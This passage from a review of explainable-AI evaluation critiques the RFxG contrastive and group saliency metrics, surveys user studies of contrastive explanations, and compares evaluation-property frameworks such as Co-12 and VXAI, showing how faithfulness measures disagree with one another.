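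Classifiers can confuse objects whose names are unrelated in meaning. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a screwdriver to which GoogLeNet gave a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". A user who saw that output would want to know why the network favored "screwdriver" over "syringe". The two words are far apart in WordNet, so the rule in RFxG would probably pick a different tool as the alternative.

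Xie and colleagues instead group classes that often appear together among a network's top predictions, and explain the output in two stages. For one image, the top five labels were cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). The first stage contrasted the cello and violin with the other three, and only located two different instruments, on the right and left of the picture. The second stage contrasted the cello with the violin, and highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". Violin was a more useful contrast with cello than acoustic guitar was, despite its lower probability, because "cello" and "violin" were possible labels for the same object.

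This method already combined contrast with broad and narrow categories in 2023. RFxG adds a general vocabulary for the combinations and a measure for each of four questions.

### Four new faithfulness scores

All four metrics are variations on deletion. They black out the most highlighted 10 per cent of the pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and take the area under the resulting curve. P(A, α) is the model's probability of class A after the most highlighted share α of the pixels is blacked out, and P(A, 0) is its probability on the intact image. G is the group containing A, and H is a different group.

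The Contrastive Contrastivity Score is for two classes ("why sports car and not convertible?"):

CCS = area under [P(A, α) − P(B, α)]

Class Group Contrastivity is for a class against its group ("why sports car and not another car?"):

CGC = area under ½ { mean over k in G of [P(k, α) − P(k, 0)] + [P(A, 0) − P(A, α)] }

The Pointwise Group Score is for a group on its own ("why car?"):

PGS = area under { mean over k in G of [P(k, 0) − P(k, α)] }

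The Contrastive Group Score is for two groups ("why car and not truck?"):

CGS = area under ½ { mean over k in G of [P(k, 0) − P(k, α)] + mean over j in H of [P(j, α) − P(j, 0)] }

Higher scores are better on all of these metrics. If a map shows what makes the picture a car and not a truck, blacking out the highlighted pixels should lower the model's probability for "car" and raise its probability for "truck". CGS is the sum of these two effects.

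CCS is odder. A is the class the model predicts and B is the runner-up, and a high score means that A stays ahead as the highlighted pixels are removed. This fits the paper's definition of the map as explaining why B *over* A, though it would be strange for a map of the evidence for A. The example question, "why sports car and not convertible?", doesn't match that definition, because it is about why the winner beat the runner-up.

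The small model makes the difference concrete. The scores 3 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. The Shapley values for B − A are (0, −0.5, −0.5), so x1 ranks first:

- without x1, the scores are 1 and 0, and the gap is still 0.46
- without x1 and x2, both scores are 0, and the gap is 0

The average gap is 0.23. The map for A over B, (0, 0.5, 0.5), ranks x2 and x3 first. Removing x2 ties the classes at 2, and removing x3 as well changes nothing, so the average gap is 0. Each map is correct for its own question, but only the one that favours B gets a good score. Running CCS on maps that favour A would rank the best explanations last.

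The definition and the example question are easier to reconcile for methods that keep negative values. For these methods, the map for B over A is the map for A over B with the signs reversed. CCS therefore tests the "why sports car?" map from its lowest values up, first removing whatever contributes least to A's lead.

This still makes a high CCS harder to interpret than Elisha and colleagues suggest. They write that it shows the removed regions are critical for distinguishing B from A. In the small model, removing x1 first gives the best available score, even though x1 does nothing to distinguish them. Blacking out a patch of empty sky would also leave A's lead intact.

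### The case against the older scores

Researchers had already proposed metrics for contrastive maps, and Elisha and colleagues find fault with three of them. Two come from Xie and colleagues, who delete pixels in the order of the map for A over B and track a contrastive score, s = P(A) × (1 − P(B)). It should fall quickly, because A becomes less probable and B more so. With n for the number of pixels in the image and m for the number whose value is at least half the map's maximum, the metrics are:

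CAUC = (1/n) × [sum of s over the first m steps of the deletion]

CDROP = (s before deletion − s after deleting all m pixels) / log₂(1 + max(m, τ)/τ)

CAUC is an area like the one in ordinary deletion, and lower is better. Higher is better for CDROP, which leaves the drop unchanged if the map's salient pixels make up no more than a threshold τ, set at 5 per cent of the image. If the map has more, the drop is divided by a number greater than 1, on the grounds that too many highlighted pixels distract a human viewer. In the cello example, the two-stage map had 2,377 salient pixels and a CDROP of 0.505, while the ordinary Grad-CAM map for "cello" had 12,402 and a CDROP of 0.309. If the image had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the Grad-CAM map's drop was about 0.79 before it was divided by about 2.57, so it was larger than the two-stage map's drop.

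Elisha and colleagues object to the cut-off at half the maximum because it is meant for maps with many zeros, and maps from transformers (networks built on the attention mechanism) are often dense. Their objection is reasonable, since Xie and colleagues introduced the cut-off to deal with the many zero pixels in their own maps, whose order is not meaningful. Xie and colleagues also concede that a CAUC comparison ignores some of the salient pixels in the larger map.

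The other objection is to the multiplication, which Elisha and colleagues say penalises some good maps by producing "misleadingly low CAUC values for otherwise informative explanations". But a low CAUC is a good result, as the arrows in their table indicate, so these maps would get too much credit.

A better argument for their alternative, the difference P(A) − P(B), is that it still responds strongly to B when P(A) is low. Once P(A) has fallen to 0.05, raising P(B) from 0.1 to 0.8 changes the product only from 0.045 to 0.01, but changes the difference from −0.05 to −0.75. The difference is therefore much more informative for finding the pixels that turn a sports car into a convertible.

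The third metric, the Class Deviation Score or CDS, had a different job to begin with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, generate slightly altered images that lower the score of one class, and CDS checks that the alteration left the other classes alone:

CDS = (fall in the target class's score) / (1 + average change in the other classes)

Elisha and colleagues correctly say that CDS lacks a truly contrastive framing because it involves no particular alternative. It is a little worse than that for their purposes, because deleting the evidence for A over B ought to raise B, and any such rise is a defect under CDS.

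### The results on ten methods

The experiments used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base) and two transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small) to classify images from the validation sets of ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. Elisha and colleagues count ten explanation methods, five for each type of network, with IIA in both lists. For every metric, they adapted each method to the matching question. They also tried blurring and other replacements for the black pixels, and report that the trends stayed the same.

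Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) ranked first on all four new metrics, for every network and dataset tested. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) had introduced it as an extension of integrated gradients that integrates over the network's internal layers as well as the input. These are the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the older metrics alongside. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that masks the image with the network's activation maps instead of using gradients.

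| Method | CCS ↑ | CGC ↑ | PGS ↑ | CGS ↑ | Deletion ↓ | CAUC ↓ (×10⁻³) | CDROP ↑ (×10⁻²) | CDS ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.42 | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 6.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.51 | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 6.02 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.66 | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 6.11 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.90 | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 5.59 |
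| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.53 | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 5.95 |

Elisha and colleagues conclude that the existing pointwise metrics are insufficient. If so, plain deletion should give a noticeably different ranking from CCS. It doesn't. CCS ranks the methods IIA, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP, integrated gradients. Deletion swaps Grad-CAM with Score-CAM and SHAP with integrated gradients. The rank differences are therefore 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is

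1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Five methods are too few for this number to mean much, since a random ordering would do as well about one time in fifteen. But it isn't evidence that deletion misses something important. CAUC and CDS, two of the three older metrics they criticise, rank the five methods in the same order as deletion, and the third, CDROP, differs only in where it puts IIA.

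The four new metrics agree with each other even more closely. Across three datasets, four networks and four metrics, 47 of the 48 rankings put the methods in the same order for a given type of network. In the remaining one, Score-CAM narrowly beats Grad-CAM. Based on these tables, a user would pick IIA for either a contrastive question or a pointwise question about a group. The results therefore give little reason to think that different questions need different methods, though the taxonomy may still help users decide what a method should explain, as the small model showed.

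A more direct test would hold the method fixed and vary the question. If CCS measures contrast, contrastive Grad-CAM should score higher on it than ordinary Grad-CAM, but the tables contain only the adapted versions. Xie and colleagues made this comparison for their own, older metrics, and the results give those metrics better support in this respect than the newer ones meant to replace them. On ResNet-50, their two-stage contrastive maps built on Grad-CAM had a CAUC of 0.0058, against 0.0075 for separate maps of each class, and a CDROP of 0.082, against 0.068.

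### Scores above the ceiling

The reported values of PGS don't fit its formula. Class probabilities add up to 1, so the mean probability in a group of five or more classes is at most 0.2 and can't fall by more than that. If PGS is read as a percentage, it can't exceed 20, but its value in the table is 46. CGS has the same limit, and its value is 36.

Elisha and colleagues don't state how they scale the area, and a different scale could raise the maximum possible score. More likely, they added up the changes within a group without dividing by its size. A PGS of 46 would then mean that masking lowered the total probability of "car" by 46 percentage points on average, which is plausible. This would also explain why CGC is so small. If the sum includes A, the fall in A's own probability cancels out of the formula, leaving only half the rise in the other cars' probabilities. But this explanation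 remains a guess, because the description of the set-up leaves A out of the group for contrastive questions.

Because the groups vary in size, dividing by group size could change a ranking based on PGS, though probably not enough to displace IIA.

Comparing scores between columns does not show which question is harder, because the columns measure different quantities. CCS is the size of a lead, PGS is the size of a fall, and CGC may contain only half of one effect. Elisha and colleagues nevertheless infer that groups are easier to explain faithfully than single classes, since PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC. They also infer from the gap between CCS and CGC that a contrast with one class may be easier than a contrast with a whole group.

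### A metric judged by its winner

IIA came only third on CDROP, one of the older metrics, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, with both convolutional networks on all three datasets. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising given IIA's "overall superiority" and focused maps, and suggest that CDROP may not capture how well such maps discriminate. They cite the result in support of their own metrics.

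This reasoning is circular because it decides which metric to believe by assuming IIA is superior, which is largely what the metrics are supposed to establish. Three of the four people who created RFxG (Elisha, Oren Barkan and Noam Koenigstein) also developed IIA. Researchers commonly include their own method in a benchmark, but this overlap is a reason to want independent grounds for preferring the metrics on which IIA wins.

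CDROP's formula penalises only maps with many salient pixels, so it does not penalise sparse maps, which is how they explain IIA's third place. Sparse maps may still be at a disadvantage. The scores for a map that marks 1 per cent of the image and one that marks 5 per cent are both divided by 1, but the first map deletes a fifth as many pixels and will often cause a smaller drop. This could explain IIA's result if its maps have very sharp peaks. Counting the salient pixels in each method's maps would test this.

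### The missing users

Elisha and colleagues describe their metrics as "user-aligned" and write that users rarely ask only why a model chose a class. They report no interviews, surveys or experiments with people in the paper or its appendix. They base the claim on examples and on earlier literature about how people explain things to each other. They correctly describe user studies as costly and often tied to one task, but Xie and colleagues had run one with 120 students and Wang and colleagues one with 100.

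The metrics measure faithfulness. At best they can establish that a map is a correct answer to "why car and not truck?", but they don't measure whether users want to know that. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the appendix, where they leave measures of usefulness for particular tasks to future work.

There is less evidence for granularity than for contrast. The saliency-card interviews offer some indirect support for contrast, since the participants cared about label sensitivity. None of the ten saliency-card attributes concerned the breadth of the category, so the interviewers never asked about it. The appendix to RFxG suggests that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an organ, while patients might benefit from ones about a specific lesion. The reverse could easily be true, since a diagnosis can depend on a small area of the image.

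## Whether people want contrastive explanations and gain from them

The case for contrastive maps comes from philosophy and psychology. In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton used the term *fact* for the event someone asks about and *foil* for the alternative they have in mind. People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?" without stating the foil. Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research concluded that the explanations people seek and give are mostly contrastive, and many AI researchers took up the idea. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) summarises two reasons to give contrastive answers. The foil shows what the person expected, and so where their knowledge has a gap. A contrastive answer is also shorter, because it can leave out what the fact and foil share.

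Applied to saliency maps, the argument runs:

1. People who ask why a model gave an output have an alternative in mind.
2. An explanation should answer the question the person is asking.
3. A contrastive map answers that question.
4. So a contrastive map should serve people better than a pointwise one.

The first premise is empirical, and most of the evidence for it comes from people explaining things to each other, not from people looking at heatmaps. Buçinca and colleagues cite one exception, though, a study in which clinicians said they would prefer AI systems to compare their suggestions with the existing standard of care. The second premise is a norm that is hard to object to, but it doesn't imply that a person who gets the right answer will do anything better afterwards.

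Zhang and Lim (2021) dispute the third premise in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*. They think that someone who asks "why A rather than B?" wants to know how the input would have to differ for the model to answer B, and that subtracting one set of attributions from another doesn't tell them this. A map can highlight the snout as the difference between a bull mastiff and a boxer without showing what a boxer's snout looks like.

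Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people can read the answer from the map and use it, which only an experiment can show.

### When the system has to guess the alternative

People often don't state their foil, so the system has to choose one, and a wrong guess can be worse than no contrast at all. In the small model, A scores 3 and B = 2·x1 scores 2. If we add a third class, C = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1), it scores 1. A system that contrasts A with the runner-up gives the Shapley values for A − B, which are (0, 0.5, 0.5). But a reader who expected C needs the values for A − C, which are (2, 0, 0). The A − B map gives no weight to x1, the only feature that matters to this reader's question. The ordinary map for A, (2, 0.5, 0.5), would have ranked x1 first.

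Buçinca and colleagues object to the usual practice of taking the model's closest alternative as the foil, because people may be confused about something else. They trained a second model to predict what a person would choose, and used its prediction as the foil.

Their participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while the contrastive one mentioned that many people would choose resistance training and explained that pilates does more for flexibility. To find such differences, the system multiplied each feature by its weight in a linear scoring model for both exercises, then subtracted one set of products from the other. The result is a contrastive attribution, but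 GPT-4 turned it into prose, so participants never saw the numbers.

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. The table gives the share of correct answers on the last five, adjusted for scores on the first five. Cohen's d is the difference from the group without AI, measured in standard deviations.

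| Support during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 0.47 | 0.65 |

People who saw the predicted foil learned more than people who saw ordinary explanations, by about 0.4 of a question out of five (d = 0.35, 95 per cent CI 0.11 to 0.60). People who saw a random foil did barely better than those who saw ordinary explanations. This suggests that contrast alone helps little and that the choice of foil matters, though the difference between the random and predicted foils was only marginally significant.

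The result for the participant's own choice doesn't fit the theory well. People in this group gave their answer before they saw the explanation, so the system didn't have to guess it, but they did not significantly outperform the group with ordinary explanations (d = 0.16, interval from −0.08 to 0.40). This may be partly because participants who already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation. The predicted foil also had an advantage that had little to do with anyone's question. When the AI was right, on 10 of the 14 questions, the foil was the most likely wrong answer, so the explanation warned people about a common mistake, which is useful even to someone who wasn't about to make it.

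Participants also felt more competent and autonomous with the predicted foil than when they had to commit to an answer first. Asking people for their alternative avoids having to guess it, but they seem to prefer the predicted foil.

This experiment is one of the better demonstrations that contrastive explanations can be measurably useful. However, people learned how to choose exercises, and the experiment didn't test whether they understood the model.

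### What people say they prefer

People should rate contrastive explanations highly if they naturally want them, but *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes inconsistent findings from studies of contrast and other properties that researchers widely regard as human-friendly.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured preference and effectiveness separately. BDI agents are programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Their explanations list the goals, conditions and preferences that led to an action, and contain no attributions. Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, that the agent had its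 own card and that it preferred using it.

After filtering, the analysis covered 104 people in three groups: one saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. They judged three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

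One of the scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation shows how a bad foil can make a contrastive explanation worse. The contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't thought of throwing it, and recommends letting users name the foil. When they don't, the agent can keep every reason relevant to at least one possible foil, but this makes the explanation longer again.

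The effectiveness results look better for contrastive explanations. Median trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But without an explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and neither type of explanation differed significantly from that. The difference between the two types may reflect the harm done by long explanations more than the benefit of contrast. The experiment can't separate these effects because the contrastive explanations were also shorter.

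"Effectiveness" meant trust, a feeling of having understood, and belief that the system had acted correctly, and didn't include a test of performance. The feeling of understanding was significantly higher with contrast in one scenario of six (p = 0.041), but six independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about 26 per cent of the time. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues that did measure performance. In that study, contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding over ordinary "why" explanations, but they did make people better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

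### Older experiments with contrastive attributions

The experiments closest to saliency maps date from 2022 or earlier and use old models. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Explaining why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and explaining why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

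Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with two candidate next words and picked the one they thought GPT-2 had assigned a higher probability. They made 800 judgements with each of the five displays below. Gradient × input multiplies each word's gradient by its representation in the model, and erasure is a form of occlusion.

| Display | Correct predictions of GPT-2 | Called useful |
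|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 more correct answers out of 800. After adjusting for differences between participants and word pairs, Yin and Neubig still found an effect of 1.5 points (p = 0.050). With erasure, people called the contrastive version useful 18 points more often, so the perceived benefit was much larger than the measured one.

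It isn't clear which examples produced the gain in accuracy. GPT-2 had picked the wrong word in half of them, and in the raw figures contrast improved accuracy on those by 2.5 points for one method and 5 for the other. In the adjusted analysis, contrast helped on the examples GPT-2 got right, with a small, non-significant loss on the others. This matters to anyone who wants explanations to help catch errors, because when GPT-2 was wrong, participants answered correctly only about half the time with any display, no better than chance.

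The set-up also favoured contrastive explanations. The two candidate words were the fact and the foil, so participants always had the right alternative in front of them, and they could see the explanation while they answered. The study therefore shows that people can learn slightly more about a prediction from a contrastive map of it, but not that they can predict GPT-2's output on new sentences without a map.

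Zhang and Lim tested contrastive saliency on recordings of actors who spoke short sentences in one of eight emotional tones. They weighted each moment's importance for one emotion by how unimportant it was for another, and showed the result as a coloured bar aligned with the words. They recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. The rest were split between five displays. Participants labelled the emotion without seeing the model's prediction. Because the researchers used only recordings the model had classified correctly, a correct label also matched the model's prediction.

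The contrastive bar did not significantly improve people's labelling compared with no explanation. Their labelling did improve when they heard the same actor say the same sentence in other emotions and were given a description of how the voices differed in features such as pitch and loudness (p = 0.0007). Adding the saliency bar to this combination removed the benefit. The finding fits Zhang and Lim's view that people want to know what the alternative would have been like.

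But the experiment had no group with an ordinary saliency bar, so it can't show whether contrast made the bar better or worse. Heatmaps may also be poorly suited to showing emotion in a three-second recording, because the tone of voice runs through the whole sentence. One participant thought the bar showed how the tone went up and down.

A small experiment by Goyal and colleagues tested both kinds of highlighting on photographs of birds. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that the 26 participants were 77.8 per cent accurate when the highlighted regions showed what would change one species into another, 74.3 per cent accurate with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1 per cent accurate with no explanation. The theory predicts this order, but the differences reached confidence levels of only 87 and 51 per cent, and researchers usually require 95.

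Newer contrastive methods have kept raising computed scores. *CASE*, for example, removes the parts of a class's gradient shared with classes it is often confused with. In the reported results, its maps are more class-specific, with similar faithfulness in most settings. The small gains in the older experiments are a reason not to assume that more class-specific maps also help people.

### Whether people ask about broad or narrow categories

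None of these experiments varied the breadth of the category, so they provide no evidence on whether people would rather know "why husky?" or "why dog?". Elisha and colleagues made granularity half of their taxonomy but didn't ask users which level they prefer.

Yin and Neubig did find signs that one contrastive explanation can cover a broad set of alternatives. They computed contrastive maps for common words against 10,000 alternatives and grouped the alternatives whose maps were similar. For "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female forms. For "black", one group contained colours and another contained words like "Asian", "English" and "European". GPT-2 thus seems to use much the same evidence to rule out a whole group, so a single map could explain why it predicted "he" and not a female pronoun. But few people would ask about some of the other groups. For "page",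 one group included "tabs", "doors", "teeth" and "stairs", which have little in common except that they are plural.

A simple study could find out what people ask. Researchers would show people a classifier's output without an explanation, have them write down what they want to know, and count how many questions are about a breed, how many are about dogs in general, and how many mention an alternative. The last count would also test the first premise of the argument for contrast.

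## Lists of evaluation properties, and measures that disagree

Contrast is one of the twelve properties in Co-12, a list that researchers use to decide what an evaluation should measure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) compiled the list in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, using earlier writing about what makes an explanation good. It is called Co-12 because all twelve names begin with "co".

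| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It sets the output apart from alternatives |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses features that people can understand |
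| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what people already know or believe |
| User | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and compactness is another name for minimality. Localisation counts as a test of coherence because it compares a saliency map with what a person marked. Researchers can therefore score coherence, a "user" property, without involving a user. The methods that Nauta and colleagues collected also include a "simulated user study", which runs automatically on artificial data.

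They also counted how often researchers test explanations with people, using 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33 per cent offered only examples as evidence, 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a user study. Only 23 per cent of the user studies involved domain experts, which is about 5 per cent of all the papers. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20 per cent.

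Most of the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three measured exactly one, often coherence. Measuring coherence alone is risky, since a map can look sensible without being faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues cite the finding that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the model.

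### Seven properties that need no users

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, revised the list for measures that a computer can calculate without human participants. They found 362 papers that proposed such measures, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and filed the groups under seven properties:

- Fidelity combines correctness and completeness, which they think are too entangled in practice to measure separately.
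- Parsimony combines compactness and covariate complexity.
- Plausibility combines coherence and contrastivity.
- Continuity keeps its Co-12 meaning, and also covers resistance to deliberate manipulation.
- Consistency now means only that repeated runs give the same explanation.
- Coverage is new, and means that every input or output gets an explanation.
- Efficiency is also new, and covers computing time and the range of models a method works on.

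Dembinsky and colleagues dropped composition, confidence, context and controllability. They left out controllability partly because the only available measurement requires user interaction, and context because it is too subjective for a proxy. Both reasons make sense for a catalogue of automatic measures, and Dembinsky and colleagues describe studies with people as the gold standard. But context and controllability are two of the three user properties, and they were dropped largely because measuring them takes users, so the seven remaining properties can't be a full account of what users need.

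Classifying contrastivity under plausibility is harder to defend. In the small model from the first section, the Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) for class A and (2, 0, 0) for class B. A method that returned the same values for both classes would be wrong about at least one of them, regardless of what people expected to see.

Fidelity gets the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups addressing it directly and three more in part. The most frequently proposed kind of measure, which appears in 119 of the papers, compares the explanation with a "ground truth" and counts towards both fidelity and plausibility, although which one it tests depends on where the ground truth comes from. The comparison can test fidelity if researchers build artificial data so that a model must rely on certain features, but it tests plausibility if annotators mark where they would look. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge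 this problem with human annotations.

### One name for several things, and several names for one

"Completeness", for example, has several meanings. The scores (2, 0.5, 0.5) are complete in the sense defined by Sundararajan and colleagues, because they add up to the change in the small model's output. They are less complete in the Co-12 sense, because they don't show that x2 and x3 only count when both are present.

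"Coherence" normally means agreement with people's knowledge, but *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, measures it as agreement between explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues list this as one way of testing coherence, though it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. In the small model, gradient agrees exactly with occlusion, and integrated gradients agrees exactly with Shapley values, so a method's coherence would depend on which other methods the researchers had included.

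It is just as common for one property to have several names. Some lists call Co-12's continuity property "stability", and others call it "robustness". Some definitions of stability also include random variation between runs on the same input, which Co-12 covers under consistency and the saliency cards cover under determinism.

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation measures for explainable AI (XAI) and found both kinds of confusion. They also found that researchers often introduce a measure without stating which property it is for, and rarely discuss why measures disagree. They propose a standard document for each new measure, modelled on the model cards that also inspired saliency cards. It records the property being measured, whether people took part, the measure's assumptions, the evidence that it works, how it could be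 gamed, when it fails, and which measure to prefer if two conflict. They admit that this doesn't settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

They fill in an example card for the deletion score. It lists the familiar problem of unnatural images as a way to game the score, since a method could highlight whichever pixels disrupt the image most when removed. The score can also mislead when features are redundant, because the model may use another feature that is still visible.

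The example mistakenly treats a high deletion score as a success and a low one as a failure, which shows how easily such scores cause confusion. Lower is better, but the template has no field for the direction, and adding one would be simple. A more serious gap is that the field for validation evidence covers sensitivity analysis, stability analysis and correlations with related measures, but not evidence that the score predicts how people perform. A researcher could therefore complete every field for a measure that nobody had compared with a human result.

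### What researchers and end users say matters

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, did ask people which properties they wanted. They ran two surveys using their own list of twelve criteria, also taken from the literature. The first had 35 participants with expertise in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. The second had 32 crowdworkers, screened for owning financial assets because the survey concerned an AI system that gives investment advice.

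The experts rated each criterion from 1 to 5 for six uses of an explanation: improving the model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how the system works with one's data, learning about the subject, and auditing the model. The end users skipped the first, which requires experience in building models. They also did a training exercise in which they had to recognise each criterion in a pair of example explanations. These are the average ratings across all uses:

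| Criterion | Experts | End users |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence (openness about the explanation's own limits) | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Communicating the model's uncertainty | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Actionability | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | 3.45 | 2.98 |
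| Coherence | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalisation | 3.14 | 3.87 |
| Novelty | 2.82 | 3.04 |

Both groups ranked the same four criteria highest, with faithfulness first. The importance of some criteria depended heavily on the use. Across both groups, completeness scored 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. Comprehensibility ranked first for assessing a model's abilities, at 4.24, but scored only 3.60 for auditing. One expert explained that leaving out some details could help people who are new to a system.

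The clearest disagreement was about personalisation. End users rated it 4.09 for adjusting a system, and experts rated it 2.94. Liao and colleagues also report that experts care more about interactivity, but the evidence is thin. Experts rated it higher for decision support (4.29 against 3.81), but averaged over the five uses that both groups rated, the difference is only about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for personalisation. The groups did not differ significantly in how their priorities changed with the use (p = 0.53), though with 67 people the test could have missed a real difference.

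The ratings don't fit well with what researchers measure. Both groups put uncertainty and translucence near the top, but Dembinsky and colleagues excluded confidence from their framework, and none of their seven properties covers whether an explanation makes its limits clear. They do include parsimony, and 51 of the papers they collected propose a measure of an explanation's size, but end users rated compactness the least important of the twelve. A concise explanation could still help them, since people don't always know what improves their performance, but these ratings don't support assuming that users want one.

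The top rating for faithfulness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey defined a faithful explanation as one that is "truthful to how the AI gives recommendations", and few people would call truthfulness unimportant. Nobody in the survey used an explanation to do a task, so the ratings don't measure how well people understood a faithful explanation or whether they could tell it from an unfaithful one. The list also left out contrast and the breadth of the category, so the surveys can't fill the gap in the evidence for RFxG.

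### Measures of one property that rank methods differently

Even if everyone agreed that faithfulness mattered most, researchers would still have to choose how to measure it. In the small model, (2, 1, 1) correctly predicts the effect of removing x2 alone, and (2, 0.5, 0.5) correctly predicts the effect of removing x2 and x3 together. A faithfulness measure that removes features one at a time will therefore score the first explanation higher, while one that removes x2 and x3 together will score the second higher.

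Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments that existing evaluations make implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. An older comparison by Gomez and colleagues shows how much the measures can disagree. They evaluated six kinds of map for the same bird classifier, using deletion, insertion and two correlations. The correlations check whether hiding or revealing the highest-scoring areas of a map changes the output most. All four measures would fall under correctness in Co-12.

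| Map | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | Deletion correlation ↑ | Insertion correlation ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | **0.0161** | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | **0.27** | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | **−0.04** |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | **0.57** | −0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| AM (apparently a plain activation map) | 0.0362 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

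A different map comes first on each of the four measures. The last column means little because all its values are close to zero. But deletion and insertion, the two most common faithfulness scores, disagree on 5 of the 15 pairs of maps, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.37. Grad-CAM++ comes first on deletion and fourth on insertion.

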